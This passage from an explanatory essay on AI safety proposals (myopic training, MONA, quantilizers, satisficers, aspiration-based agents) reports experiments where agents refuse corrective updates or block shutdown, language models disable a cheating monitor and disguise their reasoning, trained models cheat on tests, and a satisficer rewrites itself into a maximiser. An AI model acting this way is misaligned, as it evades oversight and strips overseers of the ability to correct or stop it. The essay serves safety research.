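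Hudson tested a similar problem on a grid, training 64 agents with each method. When an agent crossed a certain square, the authorised shutdown signal came 90 per cent of the time. Agents with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for agents with ordinary rewards. In 62.5 per cent of runs, agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button that blocked the signal. When the signal was already off, the agents with the transformation reached the target every time.

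In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Agents with ordinary rewards refused about 95 per cent of the updates, while agents with the transformation accepted 95 to 98 per cent. A large bonus for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce.

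Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was to pass without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time. With a goal based on the transformation, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated, as instructed, on about 92 per cent of tasks.

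This is weaker evidence than the grid results. The second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may show only that the models follow a direct instruction. Hudson suggests a test that trains models on the transformed reward, which would be more informative.

### Who keeps track of the past?

Both methods can use any utility over histories. The reward for an action is the expected utility of the whole history, given that action and what has happened so far. Nobody has to divide that utility between steps, because a myopic agent never adds its rewards together. An agent that did add them would count the utility of the same history many times.

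MONA's main guarantee still holds when utility does not divide into periods. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, and their proof depends only on which quantities count towards the current objective. Later rewards don't count, whatever the forecast measures. They also prove that a MONA agent with perfect forecasts follows the best far-sighted policy. For tasks with a fixed end, we can extend this result to any u(h) by working backwards. At the last step, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and we calculate each earlier forecast on the assumption that it will. The forecast has to cover the whole history, so the objective no longer includes a separate immediate reward r_I.

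The same replacement works for Hudson's method. The proof that the agent accepts updates compares predictions made as if the agent refused them, which makes sense for any u(h) that doesn't value the agent's goal for its own sake. Hudson also proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before the first update request, measured by the sum of rewards up to then. A general u(h) may not give a value to that part of a history, but the proof shows that the agent behaves the same way until the request, which doesn't require a sum. The bonus δ also stays outside the utility, so it can't change the agent's attitude to risk, whereas Holtman's correction did for a curved total.

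Path-dependence creates a harder problem, because the forecaster has to know the relevant part of the past. The agent that needs a total of 10 should choose a sure 1 if it has 9, but a coin toss for 5 if it has 5. A forecaster who can't see the current total, and who meets both cases equally often, gives each option a 50 per cent chance of success and has no basis for choosing.

In MONA, the forecaster is the overseer, who can easily overlook something that depends on the whole sequence of actions. In the programming experiment, the overseer averaged the correctness scores of individual tests, so ten copies of one correct test scored as well as ten different ones. Training with MONA gave the model no reason to write copies, but it didn't reward variety either. A better overseer would lower the score of a test that repeated an earlier one. Similarly, an overseer who wants the pond robot to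 stop after three units has to know how many it has already taken.

When utility does not divide into periods, the *critic* in Hudson's method, the part of the neural network that predicts value, needs a record of the past as an input. It also becomes harder to train, because Hudson's algorithm updates each prediction using the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the following state, which relies on utility being a sum. For a general u(h), a designer could train the critic on the utility of complete runs instead, but it would then learn about early actions only after each run ended. The transformation therefore needs additivity for efficient computation, but not for its definition or its central guarantee.

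### One episode at a time

Myopia can also apply to a whole episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent maximises its total reward for the current episode only.

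The safety argument is that the agent cares only about rewards in the current episode and can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them. To turn this into a proof, Cohen and colleagues also need an assumption about which models of the world the agent will learn, since an agent with a false model might expect outside events to affect its reward.

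This design adds up rewards within each episode, but the four steps would work equally well if the agent cared about the episode's worst moment or about reaching a threshold, because they depend only on the boundary between episodes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, by showing that its predictions about whole episodes become accurate. That accuracy would be enough for any bounded utility over an episode's history.

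Preferences that span several episodes are harder to satisfy. Suppose the operator wants a series of research proposals that explore different ideas. The value of today's proposal depends on last week's. The operator can give a lower reward to a proposal that repeats an earlier one without giving the agent a reason to look beyond today. But the agent also has no reason to save a good idea for a later episode in which it would be more useful. The operator must also reward each proposal before anyone outside has tried it, so the reward is a forecast, as in MONA.

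The agent is theoretical, and Cohen and colleagues say it is "not remotely tractable". It would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

### Training loops that look further ahead

Even if every reward is well defined and γ is 0, the training process can still favour agents that sacrifice reward now for reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

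| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defection always earns half a point more than cooperation now, but it lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A myopic agent should defect, and agents trained with a simple learning algorithm at γ = 0 did so.

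Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate got higher rewards at later steps, so their copies spread, and many populations ended up cooperating. This happened more often when the populations were larger and the replacements more frequent. Selection produced this cooperation without any individual agent having to look ahead. The outer loop didn't need a sum of rewards either, since it ranked agents only by their reward on the last step before each comparison.

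Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, with agents cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because these agents couldn't see their previous move and usually repeated it, they mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was. If the state had included the previous move, the agent could have learned that defecting earns more now, whatever its previous move. A record of the past can therefore help keep an agent myopic, as well as help it plan.

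Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that a different agent received the benefit of cooperating. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game, although agents in small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests more. The training could improve accuracy by making readers more predictable, which is the problem Bob faced.

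Myopic training can undo a habit an agent has already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started one camera test with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. But developers also choose between finished models, and that choice can work like an outer loop. In the programming experiment, the model that cheated earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, so a developer choosing between them by reward would have kept the model that cheated.

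## Do agents that aim for good enough still need a sum?

Myopia restrains an agent by limiting how far it looks ahead. Another way to restrain an agent is to give it a modest goal. An AI that maximizes paperclips can always use more steel, but one whose goal is ten paperclips might stop once it has them.

Herbert Simon called settling for good enough *satisficing*. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. A shopper who satisfices buys the first jam that meets their standards instead of comparing every jar. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned whether people can calculate which option ranks highest on their scale of preferences. AI safety researchers worry about nearly the opposite, that a system will find the highest-scoring option and that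 this option will be an extreme one its designers never considered.

### Three kinds of target

"Good enough" can apply to each period, to the total or to the expected total. Here are three plans for a robot that collects cans over two days:

| Plan | Days with at least 5 cans | Chance of at least 10 in total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on each day | 2 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 on the first day, none on the second | 1 | 100% | 10 |
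| A coin toss between 20 and none on the first day, none on the second | 0.5 on average | 50% | 10 |

If the robot has to collect 5 cans a day, only the first plan is good enough. If it has to collect 10 in total, the second is too. If only its expected total has to be 10, all three are.

The daily target is additive, because the robot can score 1 for each day that meets it and add up the scores. The target for the total is the threshold preference from earlier, which isn't additive, though a utility over histories can represent it. No utility over histories can represent the target for the expected total. The robot prefers 10 cans for certain to 9, because only 10 meets the target. But a coin toss between 10 and 20 and a coin toss between 9 and 20 both meet it, so the robot is indifferent between them, which violates independence. The cleaning robot's limit on average breakages had the same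 problem.

But expected totals are much easier to calculate. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) shows this for treatment budgets. The expected total cost is always the sum of the expected costs at each stage, but the chance of exceeding the budget isn't always a sum of one term per stage. Suppose each patient has a 50 per cent chance of needing treatment at each of two stages, and the budget covers one treatment per patient. The expected number of treatments per patient is 1, regardless of how the stages are linked. But the share of patients who exceed the budget is half if the same patients need treatment at both stages, and zero if every patient needs treatment exactly once.

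### One step before the deadline

An agent needs a total of 10 and has 8, with one step left. It can take a certain gain of 1 or a 20 per cent chance of gaining 2. The certain gain would leave it at 9, which is worth nothing to it, so it gambles, even though the gamble gains only 0.4 on average. It would still gamble if doing so broke something valuable, because only the total counts. The robot with a daily quota rushed after an interruption for the same reason.

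Once the agent has 10, it is indifferent between all actions that leave it with at least 10, so it could switch itself off, carry on working or flood the building. The goal gives it no reason either to cause harm or to avoid it, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. Exact ties are rare for a maximiser but very common for a satisficer. A fixed impact budget has a similar problem, because it does not penalise harm below the limit.

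A designer could instead fix the probability of success and let the agent aim as high as it can. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such goals aren't dynamically consistent. Suppose an agent wants the highest total it can reach with a probability of at least 50 per cent. It has a 40 per cent chance of breaking down and earning nothing. Otherwise, it can choose between a sure 5 and an 80 per cent chance of 10. At the start, the gamble has only a 48 per cent chance of paying off, so the agent plans to take the 5. If it doesn't break down, that chance rises to 80 per cent, so it switches to the gamble. An agent with a fixed target for its total doesn't have this problem, as long as it keeps track of the total.

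### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

Uncertainty can keep an agent working after it has met its target. If its utility is 1 for having at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure that it has ten, its expected utility is 0.99. Making a few spares might raise this to 0.999, and guarding them might raise it to 0.9999. The gains keep shrinking, but if effort and side effects don't lower its utility, the agent will pursue every one of them, as a maximiser would.

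In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is 9, a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips is enough. A commenter points out that this agent would also settle for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Counting no more than 9 paperclips would make that gamble nearly worthless, but an agent that maximises the capped count has a reason to keep checking that it has 9.

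Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may choose to become a maximiser. A maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility, so if the satisficer could reach its target with some complicated plan, it could also do so by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self, which might be easier. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. That seems too strong when an ordinary plan also meets the target, because the satisficer then has no preference between that plan and becoming a maximiser, though its goal doesn't rule out becoming one.

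Another commenter gives a case in which the satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

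Sally's problem comes from applying the same target to each decision separately. If she chose a whole strategy at the start and kept to it, she could plan to refuse the 9 and meet her target without changing herself. Requiring her expected utility never to fall below the target would be a poor fix. The discussion under the post suggests that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its expected utility.

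### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, another agent that doesn't maximise. It starts from a *base distribution* of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it comes close to choosing the best action they might ever take.

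*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose people would choose between 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them would cause a crash that costs £5 million. Imitating people would then have an average hidden cost of £5,000. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses at random from the best 100 plans, so the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 100 and the average hidden cost is at most £50,000. If the plan that causes the crash also made the most money, a maximiser would choose it every time.

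The general proof takes one line. If people choose action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know the cost function. If the actions are whole plans, the agent can rank them by any utility over histories, so neither the definition nor the guarantee requires utility to add up over time.

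The guarantee weakens if the agent samples again at every step. With q = 0.1, each step can be up to 10 times as likely as before, so a sequence of five steps can be up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely.

For example, suppose the fish in a pond die only if a robot draws a lot of water on all five days of a week. The people it imitates draw that much on one day in ten, at random, so they would kill the fish in one week out of 100,000. The robot's score rises with the amount of water it draws. If it samples from the best tenth of plans for whole weeks, the fish die in one week out of 10,000. If it samples from the best tenth of options for each day separately, it draws a lot of water every day, so the fish die every week.

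Sampling daily would be safe enough if harm simply added up across days. If each day of heavy use did 1 unit of damage regardless of the others, people would do 0.5 units a week on average and the robot 5, which is within the factor of 10. In general, sampling each step separately keeps the original bound if the harm is a sum over steps and no step affects the situation at later steps. Quantilizers that sample this way need additivity for their guarantee, even though it isn't part of their definition. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

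A designer could instead make each step less selective. To keep the overall factor at 10, q has to be 0.63 at each step over five steps and 0.98 over 100 steps, which is close to imitation. A more refined method caps how often the agent visits each state, relative to the people it imitates. If rewards and hidden costs are both discounted sums over the states visited, the cap limits the expected hidden cost, and an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. To protect the fish, the state would have to record the number of days of heavy use.

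### How well do quantilizers work?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. Carey ranked recordings of people's attempts by their total score for the episode and trained a network to imitate the best ones. The scores were deliberately poor measures of the real goal. For instance, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. A reinforcement learner trained on that score leaned until it fell over.

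In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than reinforcement learners that maximised the score. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also hopped much better than the plain imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators.

The guarantee also assumes that the score never leaves out large benefits. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so their average is zero. If the score ranks the harmful actions higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 1,000 of harm every time. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks are like this, because an action can have complex effects far into the future.

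A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution being safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which makes a bizarre option as likely as a sensible one and so gives none of the protection of imitating people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing as the base, sampling several answers and keeping the best. With ten samples, no answer can be more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the bound is the same as for q = 0.1. The post concludes that this offers little advantage over the language model itself, since taking more samples makes the system both more capable and more dangerous. If an agent picks the best of ten samples at each step, instead of the best of ten complete runs, the factors multiply across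 steps, as they did for the pond.

### Passing a target from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) solves Sally's problem by changing the target as events unfold. The user gives the agent one or more quantities to track and a set of acceptable expected totals, called an *aspiration*. For example, the user might ask for ten oranges or apples in total, at no more than €1 each. Each total is a sum over the steps, like a return, but the agent doesn't assume that more is better.

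With a single quantity, the agent first works backwards to find the lowest and highest expected future total it could achieve from each state. In the game show, the expected total is exactly 8 after losing the toss and between 9 and 10 after winning. Averaging the lows and the highs gives a range of 8.5 to 9 before the toss.

Next, the agent finds where its target lies in the current range and sets its target at the same relative position in each later range. A target of 9 is at the top of the first range, so it becomes 8 after a loss and 10 after a win. The agent therefore refuses the offer of 9 paperclips, without having to rewrite itself. A target of 8.75 is halfway up the first range, so it becomes 8 after a loss and 9.5 after a win. If it wins, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the 9, so its overall average is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9.5 = 8.75, as intended.

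The agent subtracts what it earns along the way from the target it passes on. With a target of 10 and a guaranteed gain of 4, the next target is 6. If its preferred action can't reach the target, the agent chooses randomly between that action and another. Suppose the target is 6, the preferred action can yield at most 4, and the alternative yields at least 9. Choosing the preferred action 60 per cent of the time gives an expected total of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. When the user accepts a range of totals, the agent shifts the range in a similar way and shrinks it if it doesn't fit.

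When utility adds up over time, the agent needs little computation to find the range of totals it can still reach. The past contributes a fixed amount to the total, so the range of possible future totals depends only on the current state. The agent calculates one range per state before it starts, in time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and then only has to remember its current target. With a general utility over histories, the range could differ after every history, so a long task could have far too many ranges to calculate.

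The definition and the guarantee don't need additivity. An aspiration for the expected value of u(h) makes sense for any u, and if the agent's state records enough of the past, the agent can treat u(h) as a single change at the last step. Dima and colleagues describe a special case in which each quantity is 1 if an event happens by the end and 0 otherwise. The user can then ask for a 90 per cent chance of success and at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident. If the state records the running total, success can be defined as the total reaching 10.

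Because many policies meet the same aspiration, the agent can use other criteria to choose between them. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could throw the environment into disorder. They also suggest some randomness, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in a special way. These criteria matter less as the target approaches the top of the range, and if a user asks for the highest possible total, the agent becomes a maximiser.

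The agent can still meet a target for an expected total by gambling, as the can-collecting robot did with its coin toss between 20 and nothing. Dima and colleagues therefore consider keeping the variance of the total low. Variance depends on the square of the total, which differs from the sum of the squared amounts. If the agent earns 3 and then 4, the squared total is 49, but the squares add up to 25. The difference of 24 is twice the product of the two amounts, so the agent can still calculate the variance step by step if it knows how it will behave later.

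The algorithm assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent knows its transition probabilities, and that no state ever recurs. Early experiments by Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with a single quantity could instead learn what it needs by trial and error.

### Keeping a quantity near a set point

With a *homeostatic goal*, both too little and too much are bad, and body temperature is the standard example from biology. A designer can express such a goal as a penalty at each step, (xₜ − x*)², where xₜ is the current level and x* is the desired one. Unlike an agent that has passed a threshold, a homeostatic agent isn't indifferent to excess. If a person needs 5 units each of food and water, 10 units of food and no water give a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50, so more food can't make up for a lack of water.

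Adding up these penalties gives an ordinary sum of Markov rewards, provided the state includes the current level. If a shortage builds up over time, as a lack of sleep does, the state must also include the accumulated shortage. Proposals that assume additivity can therefore accommodate homeostatic goals more easily than they can a threshold on the total.

Adding up penalties over time can bring back some of the behaviour that the set point was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20°C, usually to within 0.1 degrees, and its hourly penalty is the square of the error. Reducing the error to 0.01 degrees lowers the penalty by only 0.0099 an hour, but over 1,000 hours that adds up to 9.9, about as much as preventing a one-degree error for ten hours. The agent may also resist shutdown, because if the room would be 5 degrees too cold for 100 hours without it, shutting it down carries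 a penalty of 2,500. The designer can remove the first incentive by not penalising errors of less than a degree, but the second remains because the set point doesn't limit how long the agent has reason to stay in control of the heating.

Language models can also keep searching after they find a good enough answer, even when their instructions give them a reason to stop. *SimulCost* (2026) tested them on choosing settings for physics simulations. A finer simulation takes more computation, and beyond some point, called convergence, it no longer changes the answer much. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached convergence early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although its instructions said that every attempt added to the total computation. In other cases, models chose settings far finer than convergence required. Some models made the opposite mistake,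 stopping as soon as a simulation converged and missing a setting that needed less computation.
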